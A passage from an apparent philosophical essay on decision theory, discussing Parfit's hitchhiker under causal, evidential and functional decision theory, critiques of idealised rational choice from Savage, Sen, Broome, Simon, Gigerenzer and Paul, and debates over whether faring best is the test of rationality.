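Under CDT, she should pay, because paying is better by 499,000. If she expected the other version to refuse, paying would be better by 499,500, because a simulated payment would then save a real traveller who kept her money.

Paying remains better as long as the probability that she is simulated is above one in a thousand, so the result doesn't depend on exactly equal credence. Equal credence makes sense only if she expects the simulation to pay, because if it refuses, the real traveller never reaches a cash machine. A traveller who expects to refuse should therefore be nearly sure that she is the simulation, which gives her even more reason to pay.

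The assumptions about identity and concern are more doubtful. If simulations aren't conscious, the traveller can conclude from her own experience that she is real, and under CDT she refuses to pay. She also refuses if a simulated traveller would care only about her own brief existence. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate would have no basis for caring about her own future self. A selfish traveller can answer that she will become her future self but never the person in the driver's car. Still, if she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she should pay even if a simulated traveller would care about the real one only slightly more than a thousandth as much as the real one cares about herself.

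None of this gives a CDT agent a reason to pay a driver who only reads faces. The traveller imagines the cash machine while in the desert, but she knows she is imagining it. When she later stands in front of one, she has no reason to suspect that she exists only in someone's prediction.

### What the hitchhiker story leaves open

The usual versions of the case describe the driver as good at reading faces or detecting lies, but they don't explain how he predicts from her face what she will do in town. His method affects what several theories recommend.

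| How the driver decides | CDT in town | FDT in town | Updateless EDT in town | Does binding herself in the desert help a CDT agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He detects her own conclusion about what she will do in town | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Yes |
| He goes by a group she belongs to, such as people with her accent | Refuse | Refuse | Pay, if she doesn't know how he treats her group | No |
| He runs a conscious simulation of her in town | Pay, if she cares about the real traveller | Pay | Pay | She doesn't need to |

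The usual CDT advice to bind oneself beforehand doesn't help in the middle row, because an instruction to her bank won't change her accent. If the driver takes people with her accent with probability *r*, the instruction makes her worse off by 1,000 × *r* on average. Updateless EDT and FDT also disagree here, because her willingness to pay may be evidence that she belongs to a trusted group, even though the driver doesn't model her reasoning.

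It also matters whether the driver's errors are random. Suppose he judges travellers only by whether they blush, and never misreads those who do. One traveller in a hundred never blushes, whatever she intends, and he trusts all such travellers. He is right about every payer and about 99% of refusers. A traveller who doesn't know whether she blushes should treat a policy of refusing as worth 10,000, as before. But one who has known since childhood that she never blushes will get the lift whether or not she intends to pay, so refusing is worth 1,000,000 to her and paying is worth 999,000. FDT and resolute choice therefore both recommend that she keep the money.

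Facts about law and reputation could change the verdicts of CDT and EDT instead. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the driver's story will spread and cost the traveller 20,000, refusing to pay costs her 2,000 on average, twice the fare. She should then pay under every theory discussed so far. A court that would enforce her promise could have the same effect. Even if the author rules out both, a reader who pictures a small town may find it hard to ignore the risk to her reputation.

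Versions of the story also differ on whether the traveller knows in advance what she will choose. Parfit's traveller knows this, so she can't decide to pay, but a traveller who is unsure of her future choice might be able to.

She may also learn something about herself by reaching town. If half of all travellers would pay and the driver is right about 99% of each kind, then 99% of those who reach town are payers. If he is perfect, all of them are. A traveller who is certain of this can't use EDT to evaluate refusing, since she gives refusing in town a probability of zero. Under CDT, refusing is still the better act, but nobody who reaches town will do it. Mackie thought the question of what to do was idle in a similar situation. Neal sets perfect predictors aside because he doesn't see how anyone could be certain that she faced one.

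### Leaving facts out on purpose

Defenders of these thought experiments can answer that they leave out courts, gossip and guilt deliberately. If the traveller feared a lawsuit, every theory would imply that she should pay, and the case would no longer help us choose between them. Leaving these facts out isolates the question of whether the driver's past judgement of her gives her a reason to pay him now. A general theory of choice also has to give the right answer in cases that never happen, so defenders need not show that anyone has met such a driver.

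Neal uses the same method, though he prefers concrete cases. His participants care only about money and have no reason to influence later predictions. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two embezzlers will never face each other again, can't retaliate and don't care what anyone thinks of them. Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Newcomb's Problem* suggests other cases, including Parfit's hitchhiker, for readers who find the story of the boxes silly.

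Readers may keep responding to facts that the author has excluded. Neal suspects that people who want the embezzlers to cooperate are expressing a moral feeling, which amounts to rejecting the assumption that the embezzlers are psychopaths. Similarly, someone who feels that the traveller ought to pay may be thinking of her promise. A defender can check this by removing the promise from the case, as Barta did, and asking whether the feeling remains.

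The driver's method of prediction is harder to exclude from the story than courts are, because he has to base his judgement on something. An author can stipulate that the driver detects the traveller's own conclusion about what she will do in town, and CDT and FDT still disagree about whether she should pay. But even if everyone agreed that she should pay this driver, it wouldn't follow that she should pay one who had judged her by her accent.

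## Critiques of idealised rational choice in general

Parfit's hitchhiker is idealised even when an author specifies how the driver judges the traveller and whether a court would enforce her promise. The traveller has a short list of all her options and their possible outcomes, with a number for each outcome, which people seldom have when they choose. This deliberate simplification makes the problem small enough to calculate. Critics in economics, psychology and philosophy mostly accept the calculation, but they object that much of choosing well is drawing up the list, and that in many situations nobody could draw it up.

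### Small worlds and large ones

Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) explains the standard model with the example of making an omelette. Someone has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
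| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

The two columns are states, descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. The cells are consequences, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 10, a five-egg omelette 8 and no omelette 0, and that washing a saucer or wasting a good egg subtracts 1. If *p* is the probability that the egg is good, the expected value of using the bowl is 10*p*, of using the saucer 7 + 2*p*, and of throwing the egg away 8 − *p*. The cook should use the bowl if *p* is above 87.5%, and throw the egg away only if *p* is below one third.

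Savage fills gaps in a decision table by adding states and acts. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette has four states to consider instead of two. If the cook would have to choose something else to eat after ruining the omelette, "break the egg into the bowl" becomes several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the omelette is ruined. Savage thus treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy, much as updateless theorists do with Parfit's hitchhiker.

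The table soon becomes unmanageable. A dozen eggs that may each be good or rotten give 2¹² = 4,096 states, and even if a plan assigns only yes or no to each state, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible plans, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Savage called his approach the "look before you leap" principle. Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to choose one detailed policy for the rest of her life, which he thought "utterly ridiculous", and he added that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice people deal with most decisions as they arise, by confining their attention to a world small enough for the principle to work. Savage could give no rule for choosing these small worlds and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience.

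In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a large world as one that contains bridges you can't cross before you come to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that Savage's followers treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

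Parfit's hitchhiker is a very small world. A real traveller would wonder whether another car was coming and whether this driver was dangerous, and she could not put a firm number on his skill at reading faces. Whoever models the problem has to decide which of these doubts to leave out, and that decision can change the answer. For example, CDT and EDT switched from recommending refusal to recommending payment when the traveller allowed for a small chance that the driver's story would spread.

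The model also assumes unlimited reasoning ability. Savage noticed that one of his own examples, uncertainty about the digits of pi, was "a little anomalous", because a person could work out the digits by logic alone. An ideal agent would already have worked them out, but real people are uncertain about many things that follow from what they already know.

### Preferences that cover every option

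*Rationality* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes the textbook model, in which an agent's preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if she can compare any two options, and transitive if, whenever *a* is at least as good as *b* for her and *b* is at least as good as *c*, *a* is at least as good as *c*.

Completeness is the easier of the two to doubt. Savage suggests that if a person is indifferent between two acts, adding a tiny bonus to one of them should decide the matter. Someone torn between a career as a judge and a career as a cellist may find that an extra $100 for either one doesn't decide it. She then neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

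The traveller could be in the same position about cheating. Suppose she can say only that cheating would lower her utility by between 500 and 5,000. Refusing in town is then worth between 995,000 and 999,500, and paying is worth 999,000, so at the cash machine she has no definite preference. In the desert her indecision doesn't matter, because paying is by far the better policy whichever figure she uses.

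Blume and Easley point out that economists can develop utility theory without completeness. The model can therefore do without that assumption, but it then gives people no advice in some of the cases where they most want it.

### The last apple

Standard theory also assumes that a person's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts an example that the economist Amartya Sen used to challenge this assumption. A guest at a party sees one apple left on the table. She would enjoy it, but she takes nothing because she doesn't want to look greedy. If there were two apples, she would take one.

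The guest's choices violate contraction consistency, under which an agent who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it after other options are removed. She takes a particular apple when she could instead take another apple or nothing, but takes nothing when the other apple is removed. She also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks one option over another should never pick the second when the first is available.

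The condition looks reasonable in other cases. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) illustrates it with a diner who prefers apple pie to brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. She doesn't want the crème caramel, so it is hard to see why it should affect her choice between the other two. Yet even she might have a reason, as a well-known 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggests. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, then changes to steak when he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He wants neither, but he takes them as a sign that the chef can cook steak well.

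The guest's reason is simpler. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her and looking greedy is worth −8. Taking the last apple is then worth −3 and taking nothing is worth 0, so she leaves it. Taking one of two apples doesn't look greedy, so it is worth 5 and she takes one. She cares about the same two things to the same degree on both occasions, and each time she chooses the option worth more to her.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An observer who recorded only what a guest took from the table could not tell whether the guest was being polite or acting on a whim.

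### Describing the outcomes more finely

A natural reply is that the guest never faced the same option twice. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes, and if we describe them separately, she breaks no condition. John Broome examined this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man called Maurice. Mamou retells Maurice's story in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018).

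Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. Because his preferences run in a circle, a dealer can exploit him with what philosophers call a money pump. If he holds a mountaineering ticket and would pay 10 for each swap he prefers, the dealer can sell him Rome, then a week at home, then the mountaineering ticket again, leaving him 30 poorer with the ticket he started with.

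Maurice answers that there are two ways of staying at home. He has a pleasant week if he has turned down Rome, but looks like a coward if he has turned down mountaineering. He therefore ranks home (having turned down Rome) first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home (having turned down mountaineering), so his preferences are no longer circular.

Broome accepts that outcomes sometimes need finer descriptions, but he worries about allowing them without limit. If Maurice may always distinguish an outcome by what he turned down to get it, he can make any set of choices transitive. Transitivity then rules out no choices, so it is useless as a requirement of rationality. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

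Broome suggests two ways to prevent it. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people distinguish outcomes however they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Both need a judgement about which differences can justify a preference, and the axioms don't supply one. Broome thinks this refutes the view, associated with David Hume, that people can rationally prefer anything as long as their preferences are consistent.

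James Dreier tried to save the Humean view by asking Maurice for more preferences. If avoiding cowardice really matters to Maurice, he should also prefer a week at home, having turned down Rome, to a week of mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational after all.

Mamou finds Dreier's test unreliable. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so the outcome that varies for her is Rome. She might enjoy mountaineering more than any week at home and so fail the test, though her choices make as much sense as his. Dreier could extend the test to every comparison of this kind, but then Mauricette would have to consult a long list of impossible choices to count as rational.

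A similar complaint is common in the social sciences. Hodgson (2003), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, recalls early models of elections which predicted that nobody would vote, since voting takes time and one vote hardly ever changes the result. Because many people do vote, theorists then assumed that people get utility from the act of voting, and their predictions improved. Hodgson objects that the theory itself explained nothing, because a suitable assumption could have made it fit any behaviour. He doesn't claim that the assumption about voting is false.

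### Keeping 1,000 or cheating one's rescuer

Suppose the traveller would happily keep $1,000 that she found in the road, but gives the driver $1,000 when she could keep it. Her preferences seem inconsistent if the only outcomes are having the money and not having it, because she prefers having it in the first case and not having it in the second. The inconsistency disappears if we instead describe keeping the money as "keeping $1,000" in the first case and "cheating one's rescuer" in the second.

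This finer description is legitimate by Broome's standard, because having agreed to pay someone who then saved your life is the kind of difference that can justify a preference. A traveller who paid drivers on Mondays and cheated them on Tuesdays could not defend herself by listing "cheating on a Tuesday" as a separate outcome, because the day of the week is not that kind of difference.

Without such a limit, no traveller could choose badly, because we could always describe the outcomes so that she preferred whatever she did. The dispute between CDT and FDT would disappear too, because a defender of CDT could assign a low enough utility to "keeping money after someone correctly predicted that I would pay". CDT would then recommend whatever FDT does, but only because its defender had chosen the utilities to produce that result.

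Dreier's idea gives a rough check on whether a finer description of the outcomes fits the traveller. Suppose she wakes in a hotel with a fever and can't remember whether she paid. If she hopes she did, cheating is a worse outcome by her own standards, and CDT may tell her to pay. If she hopes she got away with it, the finer description is false of her. The selfish traveller has no wish to have paid, so redescription can't settle what she should do.

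### Options that are good enough

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, argued from the 1950s onwards that people have neither the information nor the computing power to find the best option. He called rationality within these limits "bounded rationality". His best-known example is "satisficing", in which a person decides what would be good enough, looks at options one by one, and takes the first that qualifies.

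Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each flat's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she loses 2 for each viewing.

| Rule | Average viewings | Average value of the flat | Value minus viewing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first flat | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| Take the first flat worth at least 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| View 50 flats and take the best | 50 | About 98 | About −2 |

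Looking for the best flat is the worst of the three rules. An economist can answer that this vindicates maximising if we count the time spent searching, because 80 is the threshold that maximises the searcher's expected result. But she can calculate that threshold only if she knows how the values of flats vary. Someone new to a city doesn't know this, and learning it also takes time. If she tries to calculate how much effort to put into learning it, she faces the same problem again. At some point she has to settle on a standard without having shown that it is the best one.

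Satisficing also bears on Sen's condition. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, derives satisficing by weakening contraction consistency. The weaker condition lets a person miss some of her own preferences, and requires only that she sees them no more clearly in a larger menu than in a smaller one. Our flat-hunter might notice that flat A is better than flat B when they are the only options, but miss the difference in a list of fifty and choose B. Her choices have the same pattern as the polite guest's, but the guest has a good reason for hers, whereas the flat-hunter has overlooked something and would presumably want to correct the mistake if someone pointed it out.

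### When a simple rule predicts better

Simon argues that people settle for simple methods because better ones take too much time and effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and claims that in uncertain environments a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses all the evidence. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this on 20 real data sets. The task was to use cues to judge which of two things scored higher on some measure. For example, attendance was one cue for judging which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate. One method, "take the best", checks the cues in order of past reliability and decides by the first one on which the two schools differ. The other, multiple regression, gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues.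 The researchers fitted each method to half of each data set and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Cues consulted on average | Correct on the data used to set it up | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the old data better but predicted the new data worse. Because it had to estimate many weights from few cases, it overfitted, treating chance patterns in the first half of the data as lasting ones.

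The margin is only three percentage points, and statisticians have better methods than ordinary regression for small samples. In 2018 Paula Parpart and colleagues compared simple heuristics with methods that use every cue but limit how much each can affect the result, and found that these intermediate methods usually did best. So the 1999 study shows that more calculation can make a prediction worse, but not that ignoring evidence is a good policy in general.

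A defender of expected utility can also accept the result, since an agent who knew that "take the best" would predict better should use it. But that is hard to know. Gorazda (2021), in *Can we remain rational in the large world*, argues that the standard models work better the more an environment resembles a small world, and that beyond small worlds the only reasonable method is repeated trial and error. Gorazda adds that ecological accounts explain people's apparent mistakes well but tend to lose their power to guide decisions. Advice to use whichever rule fits the environment doesn't help an agent much if she can't tell which rule that is.

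In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver most needs such a rule. If he has picked up only a dozen travellers, he may judge the next one better by a single sign, such as whether she hesitates before promising, than by weighing ten. The traveller doesn't need precise estimates either. With the standard utilities, paying is the better policy even if the driver is a mediocre judge, so the rule "pay people who help you on the understanding that you will pay them" would serve her well.

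### Choices that change the chooser

Every method so far assumes that the person knows roughly what she wants and will go on wanting it. In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described "big decisions" for which this assumption fails, such as emigrating, changing career or having a child. These decisions are hard to reverse, and they change the person who makes them. An emigrant will come to judge her life by the standards of her new country. She may then judge the move differently than she would have before it, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either judgement.

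L. A. Paul developed the problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if people cannot know what it is like until they have it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is often both. Paul argues that someone who tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining life with one therefore cannot assign that life a utility.

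One reply to the first difficulty is to treat one's future utilities as another uncertain fact. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 100 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. She can then compare its expected utility of 52 with the 40 she expects from life without children. Paul answers that these probabilities have to come from other people's reports, so the woman would be deciding such a personal question from statistics about strangers. That may be an unattractive way to choose, but it doesn't follow that the calculation is wrong.

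The second difficulty remains even if she knows exactly how her values will change, because she still has to decide which values to use. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses three cases in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*:

- A fan of Disney water parks can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, though she knows that by then she will no longer enjoy them. She should save her money.
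- A liberal expects to oppose immigration in 20 years' time and can choose now the policy that will apply then. She should choose the liberal one.
- Someone can accept her dream job abroad, starting in 20 years, at the cost of a new friendship. She now prefers the job, but she knows she will come to prefer the friendship. Pettigrew finds this case unclear.

He explains the difference by dividing utility into three parts. Moral and political values count only as she holds them now. Pleasures count as she will value them while they happen. Things like friendship, which people value having in their lives at all times, count as the sum of how much she values them at each moment from now on.

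Suppose the woman in the third case has 40 years to live. Each year she assigns 6 to the life she prefers and 4 to the other. She prefers the life with the job at first and the life with the friendship later. If her preference changes after 10 years, the job scores 10 × 6 + 30 × 4 = 180 and the friendship 10 × 4 + 30 × 6 = 220, so she should keep the friendship. If it changes after 30 years, the scores are reversed.

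The weak point is adding the earlier and later figures together. A utility function represents how a person ranks outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but its unit is arbitrary. Dividing all the later figures by ten leaves the woman's later preferences unchanged. But if the change comes after 10 years, the job now scores 60 + 12 = 72 and the friendship 40 + 18 = 58, which reverses the advice. Pettigrew's proposal therefore needs a common scale for a person's earlier and later values, which the standard theory does not provide.

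In the usual version of the problem, the hitchhiker has the same values in town as in the desert. But being rescued from death might change someone's values. If a selfish traveller and her driver both knew that rescue would leave her grateful enough to pay, she should welcome the change for the same reason that a CDT agent binds herself beforehand.

### The case against the model as a norm

Kahneman, Tversky and later psychologists found many ways in which people depart from rational choice theory, and most of them described these departures as errors. In *Choose Wisely* (2025), the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei argue that this gives too much authority to the theory, and that the theory is also wrong about how people ought to choose.

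These critiques target procedures like the one Schwartz applies to a free Saturday in *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*. A day at the beach is worth 100 in good weather and 10 in the rain, and the chance of good weather is 80%. Its expected utility is (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 10) = 82, which the rational chooser compares with the expected utilities of her other options.

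Before she can do that, someone has to decide what the other options are, which features of each one matter and how far ahead to look. Psychologists call this framing and usually treat it as a source of bias. Schwartz considers it indispensable and often the hardest part of the decision. Suppose a friend is moving house that Saturday. Whether "help her move" belongs on the list depends on what the chooser thinks friendship involves, which she can't work out by calculation. Schwartz argues that even monetary gambles, decision theorists' favourite examples, come in a frame that makes everything easy to count.

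He also objects that in much of life, attaching probabilities to outcomes is "at best wishful thinking", and that the theory reduces very different goods to a single quantity in order to compare them. He doesn't think bounded rationality solves this, because the calculation remains the ideal and people are merely excused for falling short of it.

A single quantity cannot represent the preferences of someone who refuses to trade one value for any amount of another. Suppose the traveller would not cheat her rescuer for any sum of money. No finite penalty for cheating represents this, since a large enough sum would always outweigh it. An infinite penalty would make a 1% chance of cheating as bad as a 99% chance, the same defect that Gorazda finds in Pascal's wager, where the prize is eternal life. She could instead rank outcomes first by whether she cheats and then by money, but this is no longer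 expected utility in the standard sense.

According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book also attacks the idea that people choose whatever best serves their self-interest. This charge is weaker because, as Hodgson acknowledges despite being a critic of the theory, a utility function can include the welfare of others, as it does for the traveller saving for famine relief.

Schwartz and Schuldenfrei instead propose "intelligent reflection", in which people ask what a choice shows about who they are and what they value. Schwartz concedes that no rules separate intelligent reflection from the unintelligent kind. This makes their proposal hard to test and hard to use for catching one's own mistakes, which is what rational choice theory does best.

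### The coherence defence

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and deny that it counts against their theory. On the traditional view that Pettigrew describes, decision theory only requires people's preferences to be consistent. It doesn't cover where people should get those preferences or how to justify them. Mamou similarly argues that the theory presupposes a description that already captures everything the agent cares about, and doesn't assess whether that description is a good one. On this view, showing that framing takes judgement shows only that decision theory isn't a theory of framing, a point Savage had already made about small worlds.

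A test of coherence is still useful. Gorazda recounts an experiment in which participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice. Most judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Whatever Linda means to them, that can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

As Pettigrew notes, the defence answers Paul's argument if we read her as attacking the axioms, because people whose values change can still have consistent preferences at every moment. It also partly answers Simon, because an ideal that nobody can reach can still show which of two attempts comes closer. But neither reply helps someone who turns to the theory for advice. A prospective parent wants to know which preferences to have, and someone looking for a flat in an unfamiliar city wants a rule she can follow.

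Gigerenzer's results are evidence against a stronger claim, that coherence is enough for choosing well. The regression that predicted the dropout rates was consistent, but it was less accurate than a cruder rule. Likewise, a person with perfectly coherent beliefs may still be wrong about the world.

Sen's is the one criticism that the defence can't set aside, because it concerns the test of coherence itself. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the researchers told a second group that 400 would die under the first programme, 78% chose the gamble. Anyone who makes both choices seems incoherent, but only because "200 will be saved" and "400 will die"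 describe the same outcome. We are confident that they do because the difference in wording gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other. That is a judgement of the kind Broome said we would need, and we can't derive it from the axioms.

The hitchhiker raises the same difficulty. Savage wanted decisions to reveal preferences, so that a person who chooses one act over another prefers it, unless she is indifferent between them. By that standard, a traveller who pays can't prefer to keep the money. The debate about her depends on what Blume and Easley call the intentional view, which takes beliefs and desires to be real states of mind that explain what people do.

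On the intentional view, whether the traveller is coherent depends on whether we list her options as acts in town or as policies in the desert. She seems to contradict her own preferences by paying if we list acts, and by planning to refuse if we list policies. Choosing between the lists is a question of framing, so a defender who leaves framing outside the theory cannot say whether she should pay.

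## Whether faring best is the test of a rational choice

One way to decide whether to list the traveller's options as acts or as policies is to see which list leaves her better off. In the standard case, travellers who choose among policies in the desert can expect 989,010, and those who choose among acts in town can expect 10,000. Many supporters of FDT think this settles the question in favour of policies, because a theory of choice ought to help agents get what they want. Critics reply that the comparison is not neutral, since among travellers who reach town, those who refuse to pay do better.

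### The argument from results

One-boxers often argue against two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" The argument's first premise is that agents who follow one theory end up with more of what they value than agents who follow another. The second is that a theory is worse if its followers do worse by their own standards. Most philosophers accept the first premise for Newcomb's problem, so they mainly disagree about the second.

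But success in a single problem is weak evidence. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that one-boxers getting rich doesn't vindicate EDT, because its success doesn't generalise. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point by imagining an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion problem. In their version of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is worth 1,000 to her and escaping a fatal cancer is worth 1,000,000. Smoking doesn't change her chance of escaping cancer. Let *c* be the value of that chance.

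| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes: 11,000 | Smokes: *c* + 1,000 | *c* + 12,000 |
| EDT (without the tickle defence) | Takes one box: 990,000 | Doesn't smoke: *c* | *c* + 990,000 |
| FDT | Takes one box: 990,000 | Smokes: *c* + 1,000 | *c* + 991,000 |

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that someone could do better than either EDT or CDT alone by following EDT on some days and CDT on others, which casts doubt on each as a general theory. An FDT agent gets the better result in both problems without switching.

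The blogger Bentham's Bulldog challenges this scoring in a June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. People who follow EDT are less likely to smoke, and non-smokers in this imaginary world are healthier, so followers of EDT should be healthier on average. But this follows only if the lesion also affects which theory people adopt. If they learn EDT from a textbook, the lesion will be as common among them as among anyone else, and they will have given up 1,000 without being any healthier.

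Yudkowsky and Soares also ask which theory we would want someone we love to follow. They think it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed FDT. They add that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that she would adopt the "correct" theory and do worse as a result.

MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a parent's hopes depend on what the parent knows. A parent who hasn't seen inside his daughter's opaque box might hope that she takes only that box, but a parent who has looked should hope that she takes both, whatever he saw. A causal theorist can also teach her daughter, before any predictor studies the girl, to take one box, because the teaching will have good effects. A parent can therefore want a child to follow a theory while thinking it false.

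### Do some problems reward irrationality?

Lewis and Joyce reject the second premise. On their view, a predictor who fills boxes for people she expects to leave $1,000 behind is paying them to be irrational, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well. Joyce's argument, as Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, relies on the smoking lesion. Giving up smoking is clearly irrational when smoking can't affect the lesion, and he thinks leaving the $1,000 is irrational in the same way, because it can't affect what is in the other box.

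Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a reasonable criticism of EDT, whose followers take one box and don't smoke. It is less effective against FDT, whose followers take one box and smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Suppose "alphabetical decision theory" tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor gave a fortune to everyone who followed it, nobody would conclude that those people were choosing rationally.

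Yudkowsky and Soares see two differences between this case and Newcomb's problem. First, we know that alphabetical theory gives terrible advice almost everywhere else, so we have independent grounds for calling its followers irrational, whereas the irrationality of one-boxers is the question in dispute. Second, Newcomb's predictor considers only what people will decide, not how they reach the decision, so someone who predictably takes one box out of superstition will usually find the million there.

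This shows that a causal theorist can't refute one-boxing merely by calling it irrational. She needs a separate argument, and the dominance argument is one. Likewise, one-boxers can't refute her merely by pointing to the money they win, because she denies that it measures how good their choice was.

Her reply is less convincing when the predictor isn't rewarding anyone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts people perfectly, surviving is worth 1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1,000. A woman facing Death can buy, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. Without the coin, she will certainly die. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has an even chance of surviving, and her expected payoff is 500,000 − 500 − 1 = 499,499.

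A CDT agent turns down the coin. When she evaluates a city, she holds her beliefs about Death's location fixed. If she thinks he is about equally likely to be in either city, she gives herself roughly a 50% chance of surviving in each, so the coin seems to add nothing. Yet she also believes Death will be waiting wherever she decides to go. Death isn't rewarding people for being irrational, so Lewis's reply doesn't explain why she does badly. Schwarz reports that most causal theorists don't accept that CDT goes wrong in cases like this, but they have to defend her choice in some other way.

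### No theory does best everywhere

It takes only a few lines to prove that no theory does best in every possible problem:

1. Take any theory *T* that has at least one rival.
2. Imagine a mind reader who gives nothing to people who follow *T* and $1,000,000 to everyone else, whatever they do.
3. In this problem, followers of every rival do better than followers of *T*.
4. Since *T* could be any theory, each theory does worse than a rival in at least one problem.

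Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and claim success for FDT only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The mind reader's problem is unfair because she punishes people for their theory. A problem in which a box is filled only for people who would take both boxes in some other Newcomb problem, an example Bentham's Bulldog uses against FDT, would also be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem itself as fair, since the predictor responds only to what she expects people to do in it. They haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, though they don't claim to have proved that none exists.

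They admit that their definition of a fair problem needs more work. Suppose a machine runs FDT to choose one of two buttons, then pays $1,000 to anyone who presses the other one. The problem seems fair because the prize depends only on which button someone presses. But an FDT agent with the same information will press the same button as the machine and get nothing, while followers of other theories may win. Someone could build such a machine for any theory that always gives the same answer to the same problem.

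Yudkowsky and Soares think this game is intuitively unfair to FDT. They would compare an FDT agent playing against her own copy with a CDT agent playing against hers. That comparison seems reasonable for the buttons, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

Schwarz raises a deeper difficulty, which is that the theories disagree about what it means for an outcome to depend on an agent's behaviour.

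| What "depends on her behaviour" means | Is Newcomb's problem fair? | Who benefits from this reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Her act causes the outcome | No, because the contents of box B also matter and she can't affect them | CDT |
| Her act is evidence about the outcome | Yes | Often EDT |
| The outcome responds to what she does or would do, including through accurate predictions | Yes | FDT and other updateless theories |

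Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not all. He considers that reading "tailored to FDT" and knows of no independent standard by which FDT agents always do better.

The restriction is partly principled. It excludes cases in which governments torture people for believing in FDT, but it would also exclude cases in which they torture people for believing in CDT, so it isn't rigged in favour of any theory. It is also reasonable to include problems in which others respond to what they expect someone to do, because a traveller who needs a lift has to deal with a driver's expectations.

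But the restriction favours policy-based theories when it gives a choice credit for earlier predictions of it, because causal theorists deny that a choice deserves such credit. For example, Demski prefers to make the standard precise with one-player game trees, in which unfair problems can't arise, and he scores each strategy by its expected value at the start. Updateless agents choose by that same score, so they win by definition. This clarifies what their success consists in, but it gives causal theorists no new reason to value that kind of success.

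### Ways of keeping score

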